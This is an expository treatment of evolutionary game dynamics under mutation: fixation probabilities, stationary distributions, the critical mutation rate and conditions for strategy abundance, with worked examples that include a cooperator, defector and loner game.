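Researchers studying cooperation often assume the rare-mutation limit, which can affect their conclusions. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated repeated games in which players respond to the outcomes of previous rounds. In a donation game where the cost of helping was almost as large as the benefit, a population of 1,000 under strong selection spent more time defecting than cooperating when the mutation probability was below 10⁻⁴, but cooperated nearly all the time when it was between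 0.005 and 0.05.

More frequent mutation supplied the reciprocating strategies that can invade a population of defectors. In large populations it also maintained a mix of cooperative strategies, which slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation that allows defectors to return. A chain of uniform states can't represent this mix because it assumes that no more than two strategies are present at once.

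## What happens to invasion and fixation when mutants keep arriving?

With continuing mutation, fixation is never permanent. In a neutral population of 100 with u ≈ 0.02, strategies A and B each disappear about once every 103 generations, and a mutation brings the lost strategy back about one generation later.

When mutation is rare, the fixation probability ρ determines the long-run shares of time the population spends all A and all B. Once Nu is of order 1, mutation keeps adding new A players and also gives existing A players offspring that play B. The fate of one mutant's lineage is then a poor predictor of the fate of its strategy. The chance that A takes over before it is lost and the stationary distribution both remain meaningful.

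### Taking over before being lost

Without mutation, the fixation probability is the chance that the population reaches all-A before all-B. This chance is still well defined when mutation continues, because we follow the population only until it first reaches either state. The exact formula for ρ still applies, with step ratios γ(i) that now include mutation.

Suppose N = 4, u = 0.2 and the population is neutral. When there is one A player, the newborn plays A with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The number of A players therefore rises with probability 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and falls with probability 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, which gives γ(1) = 0.778. By symmetry, γ(2) = 1 and γ(3) = 1/0.778 = 1.286. The terms in the formula, 1, 0.778, 0.778 and 1, add up to 3.556. Starting from a single player, A takes over before dying out with probability 1/3.556 ≈ 0.281, compared with 0.25 without mutation.

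Mutation favours the rarer strategy, so it helps A at first and hinders it once A is common. Starting from three A players, the chance of reaching all-A first is 0.719, compared with 0.75 without mutation. Starting from two, the chance is 0.5 with or without mutation.

The effect can be much bigger in larger populations. Gaeta (2024), in *On some dynamical features of the complete Moran model for neutral evolution*, calculated the chance for a neutral population in which offspring switch type with probability 0.01 (u = 0.02). The table gives the results for a single A player and a large-population estimate for N = 1,000.

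| N | Nu | Without mutation | With u = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.45 |

When Nu is large, mutation brings the population to a mixture of A and B from almost any starting point. The population then becomes uniform only through a large random fluctuation, which is equally likely to end at all-A or all-B. Gaeta found that the chance of reaching all-A before all-B is therefore close to 1/2, unless the population starts very near all-A or all-B.

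The effect of selection should also be measured against the neutral value. In the running game with N = 4, δ = 0.1 and u = 0.2, the chance that a single A player's strategy takes over first is 0.279. A neutral strategy with the same mutation has a chance of 0.281, so selection slightly lowers A's chance, although a comparison with 1/N = 0.25 would suggest that selection raises it.

Mutation also makes any takeover temporary. At N = 100 and u = 0.02, an all-A population lasts only about 100 steps, or one generation, before a B player appears. Reaching a uniform state takes longer too. From an even mixture, Gaeta's calculation gives an average of about 20,000 steps, compared with about 6,900 without mutation.

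An all-B population may need several attempts to become all-A. Each attempt consists of the wait for an A mutant and the time it then takes the population to become either all-A or all-B again. With the values in Gaeta's table, an attempt takes about 100 + 5,290 steps and succeeds one time in ten, so the whole process takes about 54,000 steps, or 540 generations. Gaeta's figure of 5.3 million steps is too high because the formula behind it multiplies the two times instead of adding them.

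### The stationary distribution

The stationary distribution also covers the time the population spends in mixtures. We calculated it in the previous section from the ratios T⁺(j − 1)/T⁻(j), using detailed balance, the condition that in the long run the population moves up between two neighbouring states as often as it moves down. This works at any mutation rate above zero and any selection strength. We start with an arbitrary value for state 0, multiply by one ratio after another to get a value for each state, and divide every value by the sum of them all. Hindersin and colleagues show that the computing time grows only in proportion to N.

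In the neutral population of four with u = 0.2, the four ratios are 0.571, 0.9, 1.111 and 1.75. The shares of time with zero to four A players are 0.273, 0.156, 0.141, 0.156 and 0.273. The population is uniform 55% of the time and evenly split 14% of the time.

For neutral populations of any size, there is an exact formula. Define

θ = Nu / [2(1 − u)],

which is close to Nu/2 when u is small. A newborn then plays A with probability

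u/2 + (1 − u) × i/N = (i + θ) / (N + 2θ).

This is the same as copying a random member of a larger population with θ extra A players and θ extra B players who never die or change. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model*, use this equivalence to connect genetics with models of elections, where the permanent players are "zealots" who never change their votes. As long as both sides have zealots, neither opinion can disappear permanently.

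With this substitution, the detailed-balance ratio becomes

(N − j + 1)(j − 1 + θ) / [j(N − j + θ)],

and multiplying the ratios gives a beta-binomial distribution. Corujo (2020), in *On the spectrum and ergodicity of a neutral multi-allelic Moran model*, gives the corresponding formula for any number of types.

The result is simpler in the diffusion limit, where N grows while Nu stays fixed. Mutation changes the frequency x of A players by an average of (u/2)(1 − 2x)/N per step, and drift gives the change a variance of 2x(1 − x)/N². The stationary density is proportional to 1/variance times the exponential of the integral of 2 × mean/variance. Here that integral is (Nu/2) ln[x(1 − x)], so

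density of x ∝ [x(1 − x)]^(Nu/2 − 1).

This is the Beta(Nu/2, Nu/2) distribution. It was already known when Moran's 1958 paper appeared, and Moran credited it to Wright.

If Nu is below 2, the exponent is negative and the density is highest at the two ends, where one strategy has nearly taken over. At Nu = 2 the density is flat. Above 2 it has a single peak at an even mixture, and the peak narrows as Nu increases. The table shows how much of its time a neutral population of 100 spends at different mixtures of the two strategies.

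| Nu | All-A or all-B | Between 25% and 75% A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | less than 0.0001% | 90% |

The change is gradual. At Nu = 0.2 the population is already mixed 39% of the time, although the distribution still peaks at the ends.

### The critical mutation rate

The rate at which the distribution is flat marks the boundary between populations that are usually close to uniform and populations that are usually well mixed. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, found that this happens when an offspring switches strategy with probability 1/(N + 2). In the notation used here, the critical value is

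u = 2/(N + 2), or Nu ≈ 2.

At this rate, about one offspring per generation plays a different strategy from its parent. The chance that an all-B population gains an A player equals the chance that a lone A player is lost, and the chances of moving in either direction between any other two neighbouring states are also equal. For N = 100, the critical u is about 0.0196.

Traulsen and colleagues expected a perfectly flat distribution only for infinitely large N, and their simulations at N = 100 spent slightly less time near the ends. The exact formula gives a flat distribution at every N, because θ is 1 at the critical switching probability and every ratio therefore equals 1. The difference near the ends may come from rounding that probability to 0.01, which would make the first state after all-B about 2% more common than all-B.

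With d strategies, the critical u is d/(N + d), so Nu is close to d at that point. Below the critical u, one strategy makes up nearly the whole population most of the time. Above it, the most common mixtures contain all the strategies in similar numbers.

The critical rate also depends on how much drift the update rule produces. In Braha and de Aguiar's paper on zealots, every offspring has two parents, one of which is the individual it replaces. Half of the offspring copy that individual and leave the population unchanged unless they mutate. Drift is therefore half as strong, and a switching probability of 1/(2N) is enough to make the distribution flat. They used an approximation to obtain the same value for random networks. However, their simulations show that stationary distributions can be quite different on networks where some individuals have far more neighbours than others.

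### How selection changes the shape

Under weak selection, the payoffs multiply the neutral density by a factor that depends on x. For the running game, that factor is

e^(Nδ(2x² − x)).

It is lowest at x = 1/4, the balance point of the game, and highest at all-A. With N = 100 and δ = 0.001, it ranges only from 0.988 to 1.105, so the mutation rate almost entirely determines the shape. *Selection Mechanisms, Stationary Distributions, and Reversibility in Multiallelic Moran Models* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) similarly describes the effect of small constant fitness differences as a tilt of the neutral distribution.

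When Nδ is larger, selection can change the number of peaks. A coordination game tends to keep the population near either end, which works against mutation. In the running game, the peak on B's side disappears at Nu ≈ 2 + 0.15 Nδ, which follows from setting the slope of the density to zero. This threshold is about 2 when Nδ = 0.1 and about 3.5 when Nδ = 10. In the latter case, when Nu is between 2 and 3.5, mutation is strong enough to move the peaks away from the ends but too weak to merge them into one.

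Traulsen and colleagues worked through two games with a switching probability of 0.01 (u = 0.02) and fitness equal to 1 − w + w × payoff. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives up 0.25 in payoff to give the other player 1. With N = 50, the mutation rate is below critical, and at w = 0.2 the distribution is highest where everyone defects. With N = 10,000, the same mutation rate is far above critical, and the peak moves to about 14% cooperators. Weakening selection to w = 0.01 moves the peak to 47%. Cooperators do worse than defectors in every mixture, but mutation keeps a substantial number of them in the population.

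The other example was the Snowdrift game, a coexistence game with a balance point at about 86% cooperators. With N = 200, the distribution has one peak, which moves from near 50% towards the balance point as selection gets stronger. In both games, simulations of 100 million steps agreed well with the calculated distributions.

Detailed balance generally fails for three or more types with unequal fitness. The population can then go round a cycle of states more often in one direction than in the other, so transitions between two neighbouring states need not be equally frequent in both directions. Braha and de Aguiar's paper on selection mechanisms compares three places where constant fitness differences can act: when an offspring copies one of its parents, when parents choose mates, and when individuals die. Only selection at death preserves detailed balance for any number of types, and it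 gives an explicit formula for the stationary distribution. For two types, detailed balance holds in all three cases, but the stationary distributions differ.

### What invasion means now

With mutation, nearly every strategy passes the invasion test, because it grows on average while it is rare. When selection is weak, the average change in the number of A players per step is approximately

(u/2)(1 − 2x) + δx(1 − x) × (A's payoff − B's payoff).

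The first term comes from mutation and the second from selection. Suppose the running game has one A player in a population of 100, so x = 0.01, with δ = 0.001 and u = 0.01. Mutation adds 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0049 A players per step on average. The A player earns 1 less than everyone else, so selection removes 0.001 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.00001 per step. The effect of mutation is about 500 times as large as that of selection.

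Even at δ = 0.1, where selection is no longer weak, mutation's effect is still about six times as strong as selection's. This is because selection acts on A in proportion to the number of A players, which is only one here, while mutation acts on the offspring of all 99 B players.

Mutation can make a single A player's strategy grow on average even when Nu is far below 1. At δ = 0.001, this happens once u exceeds about 0.00002, or one random-strategy birth every 500 generations. The invasion test can then no longer distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. The growth comes from B players having A offspring, while the A player's own descendants still tend to decline.

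With u = 0.01, mutation will keep reintroducing both A and B, whatever the payoffs are. Selection has more influence when both strategies are common. At an even mixture, mutation pushes equally in both directions, so only the small push from selection remains. Over many generations, that push can change how common A is.

### Abundance

The usual measure of how common a strategy is in the long run is its abundance, the average of its frequency over the stationary distribution:

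abundance of A = sum over all i of (i/N) × share of state i

*Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (2014) gives an equivalent definition for small populations with rare mutation, as the average over many cycles of takeover and replacement. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen describe abundance as extending the comparison of fixation probabilities to any mutation rate. Pecho and colleagues likewise track the average number of replacers when they add mutation to their model.

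Allen and McAvoy judge whether selection favours a strategy by comparing its long-run frequency with the frequency that mutation alone would produce. Under the mutation rule used here, that frequency is 1/n with n strategies (1/2 with two), for any N and u.

In the running game with N = 4, δ = 0.1 and u = 0.2, the shares of time with zero to four A players are 0.271, 0.152, 0.133, 0.159 and 0.285. A's abundance is therefore 0.509, slightly above 1/2. Yet the chance that A takes over from a single player before being lost was slightly below the neutral value. A lone A player is at a disadvantage, but abundance also counts the time when A is common and does well.

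Populations with the same average abundances can have very different stationary distributions. *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations* (2013) compares neutral populations with the symmetric coexistence game from the previous section. Both strategies have an average abundance of 1/2 in every case, but the game can keep the population near an even mixture, while a neutral population with very rare mutation is nearly always all-A or all-B. The paper therefore looks at the peaks of the stationary distribution as well as its mean, and treats a peak as a form of stability.

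Harper and Fryer (2018) point out in *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations* that the average number of steps before a population returns to a state is 1 divided by the share of time it spends there. They studied a game with three strategies in which each earns 1 against the others and nothing against itself. In a population of 42 with rare mutation, the most stable states by their measure were those with only one strategy, but an equal mixture of all three became more stable as mutation increased.

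### How long it takes to reach the balance

The stationary distribution describes the long run, and a population may need a long time to get there. For a neutral population, Corujo's results imply that the influence of the starting state eventually fades by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/u generations, regardless of N. If a population starts as all-B, the expected frequency of A after t generations is approximately

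(1 − e^(−ut)) / 2.

With u = 0.01, this is 32% after 100 generations and 47.5% after 300. With u = 0.00001, it would take 100,000 generations to reach 32%.

The average frequency can be close to its final value before the whole distribution is. In *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) measure the "mixing time", the time until the total variation distance to the stationary distribution falls below a chosen level. Corujo proved that if u is fixed, N is large and all individuals start with the same type, this distance stays near 1 until about (ln N)/(2u) generations have passed, then drops sharply. For N = 10,000 and u = 0.01, that is about 460 generations. The drop takes on the order of 1/u generations.

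The time a population takes to approach its stationary distribution can depend heavily on its starting state. Suppose that mutation is very rare and a neutral population of 100 starts with 50 A players. The stationary distribution is then almost entirely at all-A and all-B, in equal shares, and drift alone brings the population close to it. *When the mean is not enough* (2015) shows that, in such cases, the distance to the stationary distribution falls to 1/2 at about the median fixation time, which here is under 100 generations. If the same population started as all-B, it would have to wait for mutations and would need on the order of 1/u generations.

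Selection affects mixing times and fixation times in opposite ways. Black and colleagues compared a coexistence game and a coordination game at N = 100, using an imitation process:

| | Time to fixation without mutation | Mixing time with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence game | Longer under stronger selection | Shorter under stronger selection |
| Coordination game | Shorter under stronger selection | Longer under stronger selection |

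In a coexistence game, stronger selection moves the population more quickly to the mixture where it spends most of its time. In a coordination game, stronger selection first moves the population to whichever peak is closer. The predicted share of time at each peak is accurate only after the population has had time to cross between them, and that time grows exponentially with N.

In a large population under strong selection, a coordination game's stationary distribution may therefore describe a balance that nobody could observe. This problem does not arise in the running example, with N = 100 and δ = 0.001, because selection is too weak to keep the population at either end. The neutral estimate of 1/u, about 100 generations for u = 0.01, is still a good approximation.

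## Which of two strategies is more common when mutation is strong?

Payoffs and population size settle which of two strategies is more abundant, as long as A players' offspring switch to B as often as B players' offspring switch to A. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen proved that A is more abundant than B exactly when

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

The condition doesn't depend on the mutation probability u, so the same strategy is more common whether mutants arrive once in a million generations or several times in each one. The only exception is u = 1, where every newborn takes a random strategy and payoffs have no effect. The condition doesn't include the selection strength either, but it holds for the standard Moran process only when selection is weak.

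In a large population the condition becomes risk dominance, a + b > c + d. The running example meets the finite-N condition at every N above 3, and at N = 3 the condition predicts that A and B are equally abundant.

In smaller populations, the exact condition can give a different answer from risk dominance. In an example from the paper, A earns 10 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 11 against A and 1 against B. B is more abundant when N is 17 or less, the two are equally abundant at N = 18, and A is more abundant when N is 19 or more. The difference arises because individuals don't play against themselves, so an A player meets one fewer A player and one more B player than a B player does. This puts A players at a disadvantage because both strategies earn much more against A than against B in this game, but the disadvantage shrinks as N grows. If individuals also played against themselves,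 the condition would be the same as risk dominance at every N.

### The proof

Recall that D(i) is A's payoff minus B's when there are i A players. Adding its values at i and N − i gives

D(i) + D(N − i) = [a(N − 2) + bN − cN − d(N − 2)] / (N − 1).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, and it is positive exactly when the theorem's condition holds.

Suppose first that the sum is zero, as in the paper's example at N = 18. An A player then earns 0.53 more than a B player when 6 of the 18 play A, and 0.53 less when 12 do. Swapping the names of the two strategies leaves the process unchanged, so T⁺(i) = T⁻(N − i). By detailed balance, the stationary distribution is symmetric, so the population spends as much time with 6 A players as with 12, and both abundances are 1/2.

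Now suppose the sum is positive. If we lower b until the sum is zero, A's abundance is 1/2. Raising b back to its true value increases A's payoff in every mixed state, because every A player in a mixed population meets at least one B player. T⁺ rises and T⁻ falls, so each state's share of time grows relative to that of the state with one fewer A player. A's abundance is therefore above 1/2. If the sum is negative, the same argument works with A and B swapped.

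Since the sum is the same for every i, we can check the condition by comparing lone players. In the running game with N = 100, a lone A player earns 1 less than the B players around it, while a lone B player earns 2.96 less than the A players around it, so A is more abundant. This comparison is equivalent to the condition under Antal, Nowak and Traulsen's own equations, although they describe it as irrelevant.

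### What the proof requires

The proof requires that payoffs from separate encounters add up, so that D(i) changes by the same amount with each extra A player. It also requires that the two strategies differ only in their payoffs and that the update rule depends only on the payoff difference.

Payoffs generally aren't additive in this sense when more than two individuals play together. Suppose that in a three-player game A earns 3 more than B if both other players choose B, 2 less if they choose one of each, and the same if both choose A. In a large population where x is the frequency of A, the payoff differences between A and B at frequencies x and 1 − x add up to 3 − 14x(1 − x). This sum is positive when one strategy is rare and negative near an even mixture. Under weak selection, the mutation rate therefore determines which strategy is more common. A is more common when Nu is below 4,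 and B is more common when it is above 4.

*Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* gives the two-player condition as σa + b > c + σd, with σ = (N − 2)/N. Three-player games need two such coefficients, four-player games need three, and so on.

According to *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, the same inequality with a single σ also applies under weak selection when only neighbours interact, but σ can depend on the mutation rate as well as on the network, the update rule and N. When σ is above 1, a strategy's payoff against itself counts for more than its payoff against the other strategy. For example, with a = 5, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 3, B is risk dominant, but A is more abundant if σ exceeds 1.5.

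The replacers of Pecho and colleagues violate the other requirement, because their advantage doesn't come from payoffs. Unequal mutation violates it too.

### Linear and exponential fitness

The standard Moran process, with fitness 1 + δ × payoff, depends on the ratio of the two strategies' fitnesses. To first order in δ, this ratio is 1 + δD(i), where D(i) is the payoff difference. Under weak selection, the process therefore depends only on that difference, and the theorem applies. At higher orders, the ratio also depends on the payoffs themselves.

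The theorem's prediction can fail when selection is not weak, as the running game with N = 3 shows. A lone A player earns 1 while the others earn 2, and a lone B player earns 2 while the others earn 3. Both are behind by 1, so the theorem predicts equal abundance. But with δ = 1, the lone A player has 67% of its rivals' fitness (2 against 3), while the lone B player has 75% (3 against 4). B mutants therefore reach fixation 1.125 times as often as A mutants, and B's abundance is 53% when mutation is rare. At δ = 0.001, the two fixation probabilities differ by only about one part in a million.

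With exponential fitness, e^(δ × payoff), the ratio is e^(δD(i)) at any selection strength. Both lone players then have the same relative fitness, e^(−δ), and the theorem holds exactly, as it does for the Fermi process.

For linear fitness and strong selection, Antal, Nowak and Traulsen found no simple condition for which strategy is more common. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and colleagues, where A is selected although B is risk dominant, the theorem's condition gives the wrong answer in large populations.

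### How much more common?

Mutation does affect the size of the difference. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues calculated it for weak selection and large N by balancing selection against mutation. In the stationary distribution, the average frequency of A no longer changes, so the average effects of the two must cancel. If x is the frequency of A and q is the probability that the parent is an A player, this means

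A's abundance − 1/2 = [(1 − u)/u] × average of (q − x).

To first order in δ, q − x is δx(1 − x)D(i), which we can average over the neutral distribution. That distribution is symmetric, so we can pair each state i with its mirror image N − i and replace D(i) with half of the constant sum D(i) + D(N − i). For large N, half of this sum is (a + b − c − d)/2.

We still need the average of x(1 − x), which is half the chance that two randomly chosen individuals play different strategies. Trace their ancestry backwards in a neutral population. In each step, the two lines merge with probability 2/N², and one of them takes a random strategy through mutation with probability of about 2u/N. Mutation therefore comes first with probability Nu/(1 + Nu), and in half of those cases the two individuals differ. The average of x(1 − x) is then Nu/[4(1 + Nu)], and the result is

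A's abundance = ½ [1 + δN(1 − u)(a + b − c − d) / (4(1 + Nu))].

For any u below 1, changing u changes the size of the last term but never its sign. These are the values for the running game with N = 100 and δ = 0.001:

| Nu | A's abundance |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.525 |
| 0.1 | 0.523 |
| 1 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.502 |

Selection can act only while both strategies are present. When mutation is rare, raising the mutation rate increases the time the population spends mixed and the pull towards equal numbers in the same proportion, so A's lead hardly changes. Once the population is usually mixed, more mutation adds little variety for selection to act on but keeps strengthening the pull towards equal numbers, so A's lead shrinks.

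At Nu = 10, the lead of 0.002 would be very hard to observe. A's frequency fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and someone would have to record it for more than 400,000 generations before the lead was twice the standard error.

The lead can be much larger under strong selection. With exponential fitness, N = 4 and δ = 1, A's abundance in the running game is 73% when mutation is very rare, 60% at u = 0.2 and 51% at u = 0.8.

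In Wright's model, where drift is half as strong, the balance argument gives the same formula with 2N in place of N. When mutation is rare, A's abundance is then 0.55 instead of 0.525. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues replace Nu with 2Nu but leave the other N unchanged, so their formula makes the effect of selection half as large as it should be.

### The economists' version

The condition originated in economics. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied which outcome of a coordination game survives in the long run when players occasionally change strategy at random, and obtained the same inequality for the limit of very rare mutation.

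In their process, only mutation is random. Selection always moves the population towards the strategy that currently earns more, so a population at all-A or all-B can leave only if enough players mutate at about the same time to carry it past the balance point. In the running game with N = 100, leaving all-B takes 26 mutations and leaving all-A takes 75. As mutation becomes rarer, 75 simultaneous mutations become vastly less likely than 26, so the population spends almost all its time at all-A.

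In the Moran process, births and deaths are random, so the descendants of a single mutant can take over the population. When mutation is rare, the population therefore spends a positive share of its time in each of the two uniform states, where everyone uses the same strategy.

The waiting times also differ greatly. Suppose that, in the economists' process, each of 100 players switches strategy with probability 0.01 per period, and selection removes any group of fewer than 26 mutants before the next period. An all-B population would then gain the necessary 26 A players about once in 3 × 10²⁸ periods. In the Moran process with δ = 0.001 and rare mutation, about one A mutant in 99 takes over.

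Counting mutations requires knowing only where the payoff difference changes sign. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the Moran process also depends on how strongly selection acts in every other state. With exponential fitness, the risk-dominant strategy is still more common in large populations because the strength of selection on the two sides of an even mixture can be compared in pairs, but this comparison fails when fitness is linear and selection is strong.

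### Why the one-third law drops out

The one-third law compares a single A mutant's chance of takeover with the neutral 1/N. Abundance compares A with B, and the one-third then cancels. For a coordination game with balance point x*, a large population and weak selection, Antal, Nowak and Traulsen write the fixation probabilities in a form equivalent to

ρ_A = 1/N + ω(1/3 − x*)

ρ_B = 1/N + ω(1/3 − (1 − x*)),

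where ω is a small positive number. Their difference is ω(1 − 2x*), which is positive when x* is below 1/2.

This is because, in the earlier expansion, the payoff difference D(i) has weight N − i in ρ_A and weight −i in ρ_B. Every state therefore has the same weight, N, in ρ_A − ρ_B.

A strategy can therefore fail the one-third law and still be more common. This happens in the earlier variant of the running game in which A earns 3.5 against itself. With N = 100 and δ = 0.001, A's abundance is 50.6% when mutation is rare and 50.3% at Nu = 1.

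## How can mutation change the ranking of three or more strategies?

With two strategies, the payoffs decide which is more common, and the mutation rate changes only the size of its lead. With three or more, the mutation rate can change the order. Antal and colleagues showed that, in a large population under weak selection, strategy k is more common than its neutral share of 1/n exactly when

L_k + Nu × H_k > 0.

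Strategy k is more common than strategy j if L_k + Nu × H_k is larger than L_j + Nu × H_j, where L and H are calculated from the payoff table. L determines the ranking when mutation is rare, and H determines it when mutation is frequent. If one strategy has the largest L and another has the largest H, the most common strategy changes at some value of Nu.

### What L and H measure

Write a_ki for what a k player earns against an i player. Then

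L_k = (1/n) × sum over all i of (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii)

H_k = (1/n²) × sum over all i and j of (a_kj − a_ij).

Each term of L_k compares k with one rival for risk dominance. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* calls these terms "pairwise dominance measures". They matter when mutation is rare because the population then usually contains at most two strategies. To first order, each term equals 2/δ times the difference between the fixation probability of a k mutant among i players and that of an i mutant among k players. L_k is therefore positive if k mutants take over populations of other strategies more often, on average, than mutants of other strategies take over populations of k. The average weights every rival equally because, under weak selection, the population spends nearly the same share of time at each strategy.

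When mutation is frequent, all n strategies stay close to a frequency of 1/n, so each individual plays against a nearly even mixture. H_k is the payoff of strategy k against an even mixture, minus the average payoff of all n strategies against that mixture.

With two strategies, H_A is (a + b − c − d)/4 and L_A is twice that, so they always have the same sign and no mutation rate can reverse the order of the strategies. With three strategies, H also includes what k and i earn against a third strategy j, which a comparison of k and i alone leaves out.

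### Deriving the condition

As with two strategies, the derivation balances selection against mutation. Let x_k be the frequency of strategy k. Mutation changes x_k by an average of (u/N)(1/n − x_k) per step, and selection acts on the fraction 1 − u of births without mutation. Setting the average total change to zero gives

abundance of k − 1/n = [N(1 − u)/u] × average of S_k,

where S_k is the expected change in x_k per step due to selection alone. This relation holds at any selection strength. A strategy has more than its neutral share exactly when selection, averaged over the stationary distribution, increases it.

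Under weak selection, S_k is (δ/N) x_k times the difference between k's payoff and the population's average payoff. We can write this as a sum over groups of three individuals:

S_k ≈ (δ/N) × sum over all i and j of x_k x_i x_j (a_kj − a_ij)

The first individual plays k, the second is a competitor who plays i, and the third is an opponent who plays j. The bracket is the difference between the first two individuals' payoffs against the third.

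S_k already contains a factor δ, so to first order we can average it over the neutral stationary distribution. In a neutral population the strategies are interchangeable, and the average of x_k x_i x_j depends only on which of the three individuals match. If the competitor also plays k, the bracket is zero. Two cases are left:

- The opponent plays the same strategy as one of the two competitors. Call the average of x_k x_i x_i, for any two different strategies, P.
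- All three play different strategies. Call the average of x_k x_i x_j in this case Q.

In the first case, the payoff differences are a_kk − a_ik when the opponent plays k and a_ki − a_ii when the opponent plays i. Together they make up one pairwise dominance measure, and adding them up over all rivals gives nL_k. The payoff differences over all i and j add up to n²H_k, so those with three different strategies must add up to n²H_k − nL_k. The average of the whole sum is therefore

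nL_k × (P − Q) + n²H_k × Q.

To find P and Q, let s₂ be the chance that two random individuals play the same strategy, and s₃ the chance that three do. The chance that the second and third individuals match but the first differs is s₂ − s₃, and there are n(n − 1) equally likely ways to assign the two strategies. The chance that all three differ is 1 − 3s₂ + 2s₃, with n(n − 1)(n − 2) equally likely assignments. This gives

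P = (s₂ − s₃) / [n(n − 1)]

Q = (1 − 3s₂ + 2s₃) / [n(n − 1)(n − 2)].

With two strategies there is no Q, and the formula for the average reduces to nL_k × P.

Ancestry supplies s₂ and s₃. As in the two-strategy case, the lines of two individuals merge before either mutates with probability 1/(1 + Nu), and the two then certainly match. If a mutation comes first, they match with probability 1/n. So

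s₂ = (1 + Nu/n) / (1 + Nu).

Three lines contain three pairs, each of which merges with probability 2/N² per step, and each line mutates with probability of about u/N. A merger therefore comes first with probability 2/(2 + Nu). Two lines are then left, which match with probability s₂. If a mutation comes first, the other two individuals must match each other, again with probability s₂, and the random strategy must agree with theirs, with probability 1/n. Hence

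s₃ = s₂ × (2 + Nu/n) / (2 + Nu).

With three strategies, the chance that three randomly chosen individuals all play different ones is about 0.1% at Nu = 0.1, 4% at Nu = 1 and 17% at Nu = 10. This is why H_k gains influence as mutation increases.

Substituting s₂ and s₃ into P and Q gives

P = Nu(n + Nu) / Z and Q = (Nu)² / Z, with Z = n³(1 + Nu)(2 + Nu).

P − Q is then nNu/Z, and the average of the sum comes to n²Nu(L_k + Nu × H_k)/Z. Putting this back into the balance between selection and mutation gives the abundance:

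abundance of k = (1/n) [1 + δN(1 − u)(L_k + Nu × H_k) / ((1 + Nu)(2 + Nu))]

In their published derivation, Antal and colleagues mistakenly include a factor of 1/N in the constant multiplying the averages, which would make the averages N times too small. That factor belongs to the change in frequency per step, and the final formula is correct. Gokhale and Traulsen (2011), in *Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies*, give the averages without the extra factor.

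In their paper on zealots, Braha and de Aguiar proved that the frequencies of many neutral types in a large population follow a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two types. Here each of its parameters is Nu/n. The distribution gives the same s₂ and s₃ as the ancestry argument, which is another check on those values.

### Cooperators, defectors and loners

Suppose cooperators earn 10 with each other and 1 against defectors, while defectors earn 11 against cooperators and 2 with each other. Defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators would against the same opponent, so they are more common at every mutation rate. Antal and colleagues then add loners, who stay out of the game. Any encounter with a loner pays both sides nothing:

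| | against C | against D | against a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Defector earns | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Loner earns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pairwise dominance is 10 for cooperators over loners, 2 for defectors over loners, and 2 for defectors over cooperators. L is therefore (10 − 2)/3 = 8/3 for cooperators, (2 + 2)/3 = 4/3 for defectors and −4 for loners. Against an even mixture of all three, cooperators earn 11/3, defectors 13/3 and loners 0, an average of 8/3. Subtracting this average from each payoff gives H, which is 1 for cooperators, 5/3 for defectors and −8/3 for loners.

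Cooperators have the larger L and defectors the larger H. Their sums are equal when 8/3 + Nu = 4/3 + (5/3)Nu, which happens at Nu = 2. Cooperators are the most common below that value and defectors above it. For N = 100 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives these abundances:

| Nu | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.355 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.308 |
| 10 | 0.3362 | 0.3374 | 0.3264 |

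The defectors' lead at Nu = 10 is only 0.0012. Random fluctuations are so much larger that it would take more than three million generations of data for the lead to be twice its standard error. The cooperators' lead at Nu = 0.1 is about 15 times as large.

Because the switch depends on Nu, population size can also affect which strategy leads. With u fixed at 0.001, cooperators lead when N is below 2,000 and defectors lead when N is above it, provided δ is small enough to keep selection weak in both cases. In Wright's model, the condition uses 2Nu instead of Nu, so the lead changes at Nu = 1. The Fermi copying process gives the same results as the Moran process.

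### How a dominated strategy can decide the leader

Loners earn less than the other two strategies against cooperators and defectors, and no more against other loners. But mutation keeps bringing loners back, and weak selection doesn't stop them from taking over now and then. We therefore can't use the standard game theory method of deleting loners first and then noting that defection beats cooperation.

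The exact fixation probabilities show what difference that makes. The table gives them for N = 100 and δ = 0.001, as multiples of the neutral 1/N:

| Mutant | Among cooperators | Among defectors | Among loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | – | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| Defector | 1.05 | – | 1.03 |
| Loner | 0.71 | 0.94 | – |

In direct contests, defectors do a little better than cooperators. But a single cooperator takes over a population of loners more often than a single defector does, and loners displace defectors about 30% more often than they displace cooperators. When mutation is very rare, the population moves between the three uniform states at rates proportional to these takeover probabilities. It spends 37.1% of its time all-cooperator, 35.7% all-defector and 27.3% all-loner.

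The weak-selection formula gives 37.8%, 35.6% and 26.7% for the same limit. The order is right, but the formula overstates the cooperators' lead, partly because a payoff of 10 makes selection less weak than Nδ = 0.1 suggests. At these values of N and δ, cooperators therefore probably lose the lead somewhat below Nu = 2.

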